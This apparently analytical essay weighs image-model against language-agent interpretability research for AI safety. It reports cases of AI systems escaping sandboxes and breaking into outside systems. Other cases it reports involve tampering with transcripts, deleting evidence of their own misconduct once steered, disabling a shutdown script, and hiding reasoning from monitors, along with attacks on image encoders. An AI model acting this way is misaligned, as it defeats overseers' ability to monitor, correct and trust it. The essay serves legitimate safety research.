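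The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that researchers learn too little about agents from image models to justify the effort. Cancer researchers study mice to learn about human disease, and they would stop if the results never held in people.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the agents wrongly believed a scorer would read the transcripts of their work, and that they researched how to fake, edit or delete them. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated with Redwood Research, found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better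 attempts.

The other incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given agents internet access during a cyber test because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), some of the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring.

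Both incidents support the first premise. The agents took many steps and used tools, and those at OpenAI also acted on a false belief about who was watching.

They are weaker evidence that interpretability would have helped. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. METR could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said its current monitor, which reads what agents write while reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running at the time. By that account, the missing safeguard did not need access to the model's internals. However, these agents were already trying to alter the text that such a monitor reads.

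### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can study some behaviors only once a model shows them. People had predicted for years that AI systems would behave differently when they recognized a test, but Google DeepMind says nobody had observed more than minor examples before 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team, also says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 became possible only with much more capable models.

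Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that, before release, the company tested the model on 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases it also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behavior may not show what it would do elsewhere.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early snapshot with the final model. Several of the features that had grown most on such scenarios were for fake or fictional content, which means the model was increasingly representing the scenarios as artificial.

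They then tried to suppress this suspicion. One way was to run the model on two nearly identical prompts and subtract the resulting activations:

v = a("The following is a fictional scenario.") − a("The following is a real scenario.")

Here a(…) is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, so v is roughly the direction that stands for "fictional". While the model worked through a test scenario, the researchers subtracted a multiple of v from its activations x at every token:

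x ← x − αv

Suppose x = (3, 2), v = (1, 0) and α = 2. Subtracting αv from x gives (1, 2), which reduces "fictional" and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers chose the strength α by trial and error, because a small value did nothing and a large one made the model incoherent. They tested 14 directions, four from pairs of prompts and ten from sparse autoencoder features, including one for living in a simulation or a dream.

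| Test | Unsteered: said it might be a test | Unsteered: misbehaved | Steered: misbehaved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the tempting scenarios, every direction made the model mention testing less often. Most raised misbehavior to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misbehavior, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

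In one scenario, the model could delete files that showed its own misconduct. Without steering, it refused, and its output didn't mention a test. When one of the testing directions was suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that suspicion of a test can affect the model's behavior without appearing in its output.

Google DeepMind overstates the result when it describes it as showing that the model was misaligned about 8% of the time. The figure is the highest from 14 directions, and the increase on the sabotage test came from one or a few of its 50 scenarios. Anthropic also can't rule out that some directions contain ethical content as well as suspicion, in which case steering would have directly weakened the model's ethical restraint. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of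 the tempting scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. The experiments are good evidence that suspicion improves behavior in some tests, but much weaker evidence of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

Nanda also sees the case as a win for simple methods over years of ambitious research, because subtracting one pair of activations was enough. The system card describes a larger role for sparse autoencoders, which revealed that the model's sense of artificiality was growing. In longer conversations run by an AI auditor, the autoencoders' feature for fake or suspicious content was also one of the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behavior.

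The technique has little to do with language. TextCAVs had already used a direction for "spoon" inside an image classifier, and a team could have practiced subtracting such directions there. A researcher could also train a classifier to behave well only on pictures with a "test" watermark. But that behavior would be deliberate, whereas Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and no experiment on a classifier could have revealed this. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

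### Probes and activation readers

A *probe* is an even simpler use of activations. Researchers collect prompts with and without some property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and record the model's activations on each. They then fit one weight to each number so that

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

is high when the property is present. They don't need to identify the model's features or explain how it computes anything.

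In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice on global problems, Nanda stresses that a monitor must be cheap, since it could otherwise double the developer's cost of running a model. Probes easily meet this requirement. If a model has 70 billion parameters and 8,000 numbers in each activation vector, running it takes about 70 billion multiplications per token. A probe adds 8,000, or about one for every nine million the model already performs.

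Nanda's team tested probes on harmful requests combined with *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Nanda accepts the interviewer's figure of a 99.9% detection rate but warns that it will impress people more than it should. The probe detected harmful requests rather than harmful intent in the model, and people had not yet had much chance to try to fool it. He is more interested in why it worked. The jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing but not from recognizing harm, so a probe on earlier layers could still detect that recognition.

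Catching harmful requests helps prevent misuse, but for alignment, researchers want to detect sabotage or deception by the model itself. To train a probe for this, they need examples of such behavior, which an image classifier can't provide.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that describes activations in words. The method starts with two copies of the language model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, yet the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

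During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these with other methods. AI investigators with the tool also did better than baselines at finding a flaw planted in a model. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that two other tools of this kind did not help predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but that they aren't reliable enough to be its main defense. The method can't be used on an image classifier, because it starts with copies of the model under study and an image classifier doesn't produce words.

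### Reasoning that models do not write down

Developers monitor agents mostly by reading their actions and their *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

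*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

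In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). This was a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes.

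AI developers report the same trend. Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This makes access to a model's internals more valuable, and there is some evidence that it can help. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave models misleading or unearned hints, such as a leaked answer, and tested whether monitors could tell that the models had relied on them. Some models wrote out their reasoning and others kept it in internal states. The monitors' success depended more on the task and on how much of the internals they could see than on whether the reasoning was written.

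Image classifiers don't produce written reasoning, so vision researchers have always worked without it. Language researchers may soon have to do the same. But recognizing a wheel has little in common with planning an escape without writing the plan down, and this shared difficulty alone doesn't show that practice on image models would help with language models.

### The fusion comparison

Another objection in the 2024 discussion beneath Joseph's post doesn't depend on agents. It came from the commenter who called work beyond language a reasonable but not crucial way to diversify. He compared Joseph's argument to saying that fusion research can't happen only in the United States because many countries will eventually need fusion power stations, when the main difficulty is building the first one that works. Similarly, he saw no reason why a method that solved the problem for language would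 fail for images. He accepted that researchers would eventually have to deal with other kinds of data and should check that these pose no extra obstacles.

His comparison counters Joseph's argument but not the use of image models as testbeds. An image model used as a testbed is like a small, cheap reactor that engineers might well build before a large one, not like a power station in a second country. The comparison also assumes that the same design will work everywhere. That is only partly true of interpretability, since the two circuit-finding methods ranked in opposite orders on image and language models.

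The objection also counts against mechanistic interpretability of language models. By the commenter's standard, a useful method should beat existing methods at some specific task, at least in a test setting. He said other kinds of interpretability often met this standard but mechanistic interpretability almost never did. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier debate, opens with a similar complaint that such work was far from useful and explained little of models' performance. If mechanistic interpretability isn't yet useful on any kind of model, it makes sense to work on whichever kind is likely to yield a useful method soonest, which in 2024 could have been image models.

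### Has interpretability become useful since then?

Researchers who study language models have a better answer in 2026 than they had in 2024. Steering exposed a weakness in Anthropic's tests, and probes detect harmful requests with very little compute. But neither explains much about how a model works, and Google DeepMind classes the steering as a use of model internals rather than interpretability. The commenter meant attempts to explain a model's mechanisms, which have a more mixed record.

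Sparse autoencoders are the main example. Google DeepMind predicted that probes built on their features would generalize to new situations better than ordinary probes, but this mostly turned out to be false. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda names Anthropic's auditing game as one of his favorite successes, because a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. His own team's post is more cautious, because the players also had data that included some of the suspicious documents used to train the model, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search.

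Reading a model's text can also be enough to explain its behavior. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction to prioritize. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had planned to look inside the model only if simpler methods failed.

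Another of Nanda's favorite results comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which doesn't use language. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and others extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters using positions that the program could solve but the grandmasters initially couldn't. AlphaZero also pursues an aim over many moves, so language models aren't the only systems that do this. Nanda knows of no other case in which people have learned superhuman knowledge from a model this way, and he says that it took a lot of work and that chess is easier than most subjects. Work on ordinary image models has had a practical success too. Żukowska and colleagues made CLIP much harder to fool with misleading words by suppressing one circuit.

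So interpretability as a whole now does better by the commenter's standard than it once did. The best results for alignment come from language models, mostly through simple methods, and don't depend on the full understanding that the circuits work was meant to achieve.

### Should researchers prepare for a different kind of AI?

The detour argument depends on dangerous systems resembling today's language-based agents, but AI researchers have a poor record of predicting which designs will dominate. When Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* in 2020, a convolutional image classifier was a reasonable choice for studying neural networks. Within a few years, most of the field had moved to language transformers, and vision researchers were adopting transformers too. A researcher who specializes in today's agents could likewise find that the field has moved to a different design.

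Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks artificial general intelligence will probably look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will outlast them (*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). He compares full mechanistic understanding to using a debugger rather than repeatedly printing a program's values and guessing. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

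This argument favors basic research, but not research on images in particular. Gao's examples are small language models. A circuit identified in 2022 for one simple grammatical behavior contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since trained unusually sparse language models in which about six channels and neurons explain behavior of similar complexity. He imagines using an interpretable GPT-1 to learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Small language models need little compute and already have attention and tokens, so they may be a stronger alternative to image models than large agents are.

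Google DeepMind replies that studying the best current systems is still sensible because researchers can follow the technology as it changes. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models if they arrive soon. For anyone who disagrees, it suggests topics that have remained relevant across many model designs, such as superposition. Research on superposition owes a good deal to InceptionV1. In the same post, however, Google DeepMind leaves toy models and tiny language models out of its recommended starting points because their quirks may not carry over. That objection would rule out much of Gao's program as well as most work on image classifiers.

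Basic research may also prove useful in ways nobody can foresee. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The DeepMind team agrees that undirected research sometimes produces the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it. But the team thinks researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it. The Newton example is also biased, because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded.

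Timing is a more serious problem. Olah and colleagues proposed superposition in 2020, the theory followed in 2022, and Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on the resulting sparse autoencoders before giving them lower priority. A lesson learned from an image model today would reach language-based agents around the end of 2030 if it took equally long. That may be too late if the shorter forecasts are right. AI systems that do much of the research could shorten the delay, but they would speed up work on language models too.

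Uncertainty about the future is a reason for some researchers to work on different projects, but it doesn't show that many of those projects should be about images. Commenters on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* welcomed OpenAI and Google DeepMind taking different approaches. One argued that simple monitors may not stay useful for long, since developers who train against a monitor's alarms could teach the model to hide its thoughts. But diversifying helps only if some projects remain useful when others fail. A vision transformer uses the same attention mechanism as a language model, so a shift away from transformers would make research on both less useful. Convolutional networks are different enough that studying them offers more protection against such a shift, but nothing suggests that the next dominant design will resemble one.

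### A break-even sum

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on transfer. Suppose that a budget pays for N experiments on language models, and that each produces one useful lesson about agents. If experiments on image models are c times cheaper, the same money pays for c × N of them. Each has a probability t of producing a lesson that carries over to agents. The expected number of useful lessons is therefore

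language models: N
image models: c × t × N

and image models do better only if c × t is greater than 1.

| How many times cheaper (c) | Probability of transfer (t) | c × t | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | Image models |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Language models |
| 1.01 | 0.9 | 0.91 | Language models |

The first row uses the roughly twentyfold saving in computing from the earlier example of training a sparse autoencoder, which makes image models the better choice even if nine lessons out of ten fail to transfer. The last row adds about $2,000 for people to describe the features in either kind of model. This brings the totals to about $2,001 and $2,015, a difference so small that image models are the worse choice even with excellent transfer. The transfer probabilities are invented, because the documented cases of transfer are too few and too mixed to supply a rate.

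The value of t also depends on the question. It might be fairly high for a logical flaw in a tool, such as the shared starting point that made archetypal autoencoders appear stable. It is zero for the effect of test awareness on behavior, so no saving can compensate in that case.

The calculation leaves out the cost of checking whether a lesson has transferred. If a language experiment costs 1 unit and an image experiment costs 1/c, testing an idea on both costs 1 + 1/c, which is more than testing it on the language model alone. Image models therefore save money mainly when they are used to filter ideas. With c = 20, a team could try 20 ideas on images for 1 unit and repeat the best three on a language model for 3 more, spending 4 units instead of 20. This works only if the best ideas for language models also do well on images, because otherwise the team would discard them at the first stage.

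The sum also treats all lessons as equally valuable and researchers as interchangeable. The hundredth experiment on a popular language model may teach less than the first on a neglected image model, while one discovery about deception could matter more than dozens about texture. A doctoral student without access to a leading company's agents can't spend the year studying them instead, so the realistic alternative to ResNet-50 may be Pythia. Against Pythia, image models have less of a cost advantage but also less of a disadvantage in relevance to alignment risk, because Pythia is also cheap to study and doesn't scheme against its overseers.

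## Do AI systems that see and act make image interpretability necessary?

Pythia processes only text, but many of the systems that worry alignment researchers now process images too. Leading models accept photographs, some operate a computer using screenshots, and related models control robot arms. Joseph concluded in 2024 that interpretability must therefore extend beyond language. That could mean researchers should study image models in general, or only how agents use images. The answer depends on how such an agent processes an image and where a dangerous failure would begin.

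### How an image reaches the language model

Many openly available multimodal models follow the design of LLaVA, an assistant released in 2023. An image encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns each patch of the picture into a vector. A *projector* converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model receives them in one sequence with the user's question, combines the two, and writes an answer or chooses the next action.

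In its simplest form, the projector is a single grid of weights P, which turns a patch vector v into

e = Pv

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, including Joseph and Nanda, built a model of this kind from CLIP's encoder and Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model. The encoder produces 256 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the language model's token vectors have 2,304 numbers, so P has about 2.4 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the language model.

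Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about their designs, and some train their models on text and images together from the start. What researchers learn from LLaVA-style models may not hold for these commercial models.

### Where would a failure lie?

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a draft, and the agent, working from a screenshot, deletes the finished report instead. The encoder may have misread the file names, or the language model may have failed to use names that the encoder read correctly. The language model may also have correctly identified the finished report and deleted it anyway. Alignment researchers worry most about deliberate misbehavior, and in a LLaVA-style model only the language model could plan it.

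Ordinary mistakes often arise when information passes from the vision encoder to the language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that this step was a main bottleneck in tests of chart reading. Simple probes could recover the positions of data points from the encoder, but the language model struggled to use them.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports something similar for six models. It examined 83 cases in which altering the picture barely changed the output of one of them, Qwen3-VL. Probes on the models' encoders could still distinguish altered pictures from originals with 72% to 79% accuracy. That is modest if guessing would get 50%, but the encoders held some information that the answers did not reflect.

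A combined model can even fail to recognize a concept that its image encoder and language model each represent. According to *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), this happens when the concept is missing from the paired images and text used to train the combined model. A researcher who examined the encoder and the language model separately would find nothing wrong with either.

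The language model can also compensate for some of the encoder's weaknesses. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) limited how much context the patch vectors carried in three CLIP-based models, and the language model largely recovered the lost performance. So a flaw in an encoder doesn't reliably predict a flaw in the agent that uses it.

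Two studies looked at safety decisions. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) found a single direction in the model's activations that carries evidence of danger from both text and images. The model needs this direction to judge a request unsafe, and the result held on a second benchmark. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined ten models and found that refusals depend mainly on neurons identified with text, even when the request includes an image. Switching off the neurons identified with images had no systematic effect. Five directions were enough to capture the models' handling of dangerous text, but dangerous images needed at least 50.

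These results could be compatible if the final verdict takes a similar form whatever the input, but the processing that leads from a picture to that verdict is much more diffuse. A monitor built with text could then detect the verdict well but still miss a hazard in a picture if the hazard never influenced the verdict.

### Reading images with tools made for text

If image vectors end up in the same form as word vectors, researchers may be able to interpret them with tools they already have. Early evidence came in 2024, when Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations as it processed text. One feature responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had never trained on images. One example isn't enough to tell how often features learned from text also work on images.

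Venhoff and colleagues measured this more systematically. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, first on about 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions. Because the language model never changed, they could use sparse autoencoders that others had trained on its text activations. They applied these to the image vectors at each of the model's 26 layers.

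The researchers measured how accurately the autoencoder could rebuild the image vectors and how many features it needed. For a third measure, they removed features that were active too often, took the three strongest remaining features for each of 1,000 images, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their text descriptions matched something in the picture. All three measures leveled off at around layer 18. Before that layer, the text features poorly reflected what the image vectors contained.

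*Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes a comparable delay in another small model, PaliGemma-3B. The model's image vectors barely change through the early layers, then shift sharply between layers 11 and 18. A monitor that reads only early layers could therefore detect a typed request but miss the same request in a screenshot.

Freezing the language model made the experiment clean but unusual, since developers normally train it on images. It also made the model somewhat less capable. On GQA, a test of questions about photographs, the frozen model scored 39.6%, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, whose language model is larger and was trained on images.

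Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove the delay. Their method, VISTA, keeps the same frozen parts but trains the projector to minimize

error in the answer + error when the text autoencoder rebuilds the image vectors

The second term pushes the projector to express each patch in features that the autoencoder learned from text. The researchers can then look up the features a patch activates in an existing list of labels, without training or labeling an autoencoder for images. They counted a match when another AI model confirmed that at least one of a layer's three strongest features described something visible. With Gemma-2-2b and the DINOv2 encoder, VISTA roughly tripled the matching rate on average across layers.

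It also showed that late alignment doesn't happen in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, image vectors trained in the ordinary way matched text features at a low rate at every layer. Someone who had tested text tools only on Gemma would have wrongly expected them to work on Llama too.

Kravets and colleagues tested whether the features affect what the model perceives by editing them in 100 photographs. In patches showing a cat, for example, they either subtracted the "cat" direction or added the "dog" direction. An AI judge gave 2 points if the model's description changed as intended and was otherwise still accurate, 1 if it changed as intended but also contained made-up details, and 0 if the edit failed. The table gives average scores.

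| Method | Image encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionSAE, trained on images | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE, trained on images | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Text features, ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Kravets and colleagues report that VISTA beat the best image-trained autoencoders by 35% and 47%. But VISTA used DINOv2 for those scores, while the autoencoders used CLIP. When VISTA also used CLIP, it did worse than both autoencoders. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of text features from the benefit of a different encoder.

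The choice of encoder matters because VISTA edits individual patches. The patch where a feature such as "cat" was most active fell inside the object's labeled bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP, both paired with the same small Gemma model. CLIP was trained to match whole pictures with captions, which does little to keep information about a cat in the patches that show the cat. Researchers needed to understand the encoder before they could trust a text tool to locate something in an image.

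A more basic limit for auditors is that VISTA retrains the projector, so it produces a new model that is easier to read instead of explaining an existing one. The extra training slightly lowered the smallest model's performance on several benchmarks, though it improved Llama's on most. VISTA also favors what a text dictionary can express, so it may discard or distort visual concepts that have no name, and an auditor reading the resulting list of words would have no sign that anything was missing.

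### Written words that mislead CLIP

Image encoders have weaknesses that text models lack, such as CLIP's tendency to misclassify a picture with a misleading word on it. Text in an image can also carry instructions to an assistant, and researchers have used such text to change a model's goal or get around its safety training.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that respond to misleading words in pictures. They trained probes on the class token at each layer to predict either the object or the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, where attention heads added it.

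They then scored every head by the share of its attention to the image that falls on patches containing text. For example, if a head gives those patches a weight of 0.4 and the rest of the image 0.1, its score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. They blocked heads from writing to the class token one at a time, starting with the highest score. They skipped any head if blocking it didn't help, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. This removed at most about a tenth of the heads.

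The results below are for a large version of CLIP. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that trains an extra token for CLIP's text encoder.

| Test | Original CLIP | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading words: RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Misleading words: Disentangling | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| Misleading words: PAINT | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary pictures: ImageNet-100 | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
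| Ordinary pictures: Food-101 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

Across five sizes of CLIP, Dyslexify raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading words in the images. In a medical model that classifies skin lesions, added words lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19. This weakness has safety consequences because such an attack could make the model classify a malignant lesion as benign.

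When an image contains no writing, the heads the researchers identified tend to attend to the class token, much like attention sinks in language models. The researchers also tested causation by changing where these heads attend, and found that forcing more attention onto the class token weakened the attacks, while forcing it back onto the image strengthened them.

Dyslexify is a good example of image-side interpretability producing a useful defense without retraining. It doesn't protect agents, though. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that LLaVA-style models also use the patch vectors, which the method leaves unchanged, so text in an image can still affect these models. An agent that operates a computer also has to read. It should recognize the words "send this file to the address below" on a web page but not follow them unless its user wants that, and whether it obeys depends on the language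 model.

Web agents can also fail when they work only from text. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a text list of the actions available on live websites. Of the 2,071 actions the model chose, 32.6% weren't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these invented actions before the model had written anything. Given one invented and one valid action, it would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but broke 7% of the valid ones. Across all 2,071 actions, that would fix about 574 and break about 98. However, steering lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Ready-made sparse autoencoders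 revealed no useful features, and the best attempt to adjust particular heads and layers fixed only 8.9% of the failures. Image research would not have solved these problems, because the agent never received an image.

### Robots

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually build one by further training a multimodal model on recordings of robots. Some add a separate network, called the action expert, that generates the movements.

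Interpretability methods from language research work on these models to some extent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) labeled neurons by the words each one makes more likely. They found groups associated with "fast" and "slow" that were still there after training on robot movements. In simulation, holding the "fast" neurons at a high value made the arm move about 28% farther per step on average than holding the "slow" ones there, although the effect varied widely and was close to zero in at least one setting. The model had learned "slow" mostly from internet text and pictures, but the concept still influenced how it moved.

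Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, asked whether such models understand a task or repeat a memorized movement. They studied five VLAs and one robot model without language, in more than 420,000 runs. In the central experiment, they recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them at every step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. One model, π0.5, followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Two others did so in 52% and 57% of episodes. In a test with a real arm, the researchers moved the target object by 10 to 15 centimeters, and in all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, closing on empty air or on whatever block was there.

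The experiment shows that the activations for the robot's upcoming movements specify places in space rather than objects such as "the cup". It doesn't prove that an undisturbed robot ignores where the cup is, because the researchers overwrote those activations, which left the current scene little chance to influence them. But other researchers have found that π0.5 succeeds at most 38% of the time when they move objects slightly, as one would expect if it relied heavily on remembered positions.

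Grant and colleagues also removed the instructions. On one set of tasks, where the scene reveals what to do, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time without an instruction and 99% with one. On another, where the same scene allows several tasks, removing the instruction reduced its success from 99% to 12%. Four of the five VLAs relied less on the instruction than on the scene whenever the scene was enough to show the task. This would be dangerous if it also applied to instructions to stop or to leave something alone. Researchers who examined only the text pathway would miss the problem, because the instruction is present in the model's activations but has little influence on the movement.

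The same sort of tool can sometimes separate a mistake in perception from a mistake in decision. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes before it reaches a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the feature for "about to close" is active and the feature for "gripper near bowl" is not, the paper's system, MIND, reports an early decision.

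The researchers named the features from a list of concepts drawn up in advance, and kept a name only if it still fitted on episodes they hadn't used to choose it. This kind of check works better on robot models than on photographs, because the robot's recorded position and the state of the simulator supply the right answer at each step. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, forcing the feature on made the robot move in the named way in at least 92% of steps, up from 25% or less.

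On π0.5, MIND's named features detected failures about as well as the raw activations did, with half as many false alarms. Swann and others had earlier concluded that at most one in ten such features is general, and that most respond only to a few memorized scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute that finding to averaging all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder.

Most of this work concerns robots that are clumsy or easily confused, and none of it involves a robot with a hidden goal. But it shows that a robot's physical behavior can result from how vision, instructions and movement interact, which studying a language model or an image classifier alone would not reveal.

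### Models that reason partly in images

If an agent could reason in pictures, a monitor that reads its chain of thought would miss that part of its reasoning. Several research groups have built models that insert vectors called latent visual tokens between the words of their reasoning. These vectors are meant to work like mental images. The models score better on visual tasks, and in 2026 other researchers tested whether the vectors caused the improvement.

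The answer so far is mostly no. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the latent tokens in four such designs with uninformative ones and found little or no effect on the models' reasoning. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), a model that had to answer questions about an image from these tokens alone did worse than one guessing from the text of the question. Much of the improvement in scores seems to come from the format. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) found that, in several settings, keeping only the markers at the start and end of the latent section preserved 78% to 100% of the gain.

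Hidden reasoning in images is therefore not yet a strong reason for alignment researchers to study vision. But the tests covered research models, and future training could make the tokens more useful. The experiments are also a good example of the relevant interpretability work, because the researchers intervened on complete multimodal models and measured whether a supposedly visual step affected the answer.

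### Is a perceptual error an alignment problem?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, most often misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI judge assigned the causes, and a second AI judge found almost the same share.

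The 73% is partly due to the choice of test, since 58% of the questions included images. The researchers also selected questions that had already fooled some model. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual intuition, also attributes most failures (53%) to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

More reasoning does little to improve performance on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. This may be because a model that has misperceived a picture reasons from the wrong facts, however carefully it does so.

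Kelly and colleagues call this a problem of reliability, and they are right about the errors themselves. A model that counts four mugs as five isn't pursuing an unintended goal. Better encoders or training data might fix such errors without anyone understanding the model's internals, and companies have strong commercial reasons to try.

Some of the errors are very consistent, though, which makes them more of a security concern. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. The test also put related questions in groups of four and asked each question four times, and the model got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of groups. If its mistakes were random, that figure would be about 70% (0.978¹⁶), but they were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always missed. Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes, and 15 of the 18 failed the same version of one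 spatial question. An attacker could look for such cases, and asking a second model to check the first might not help.

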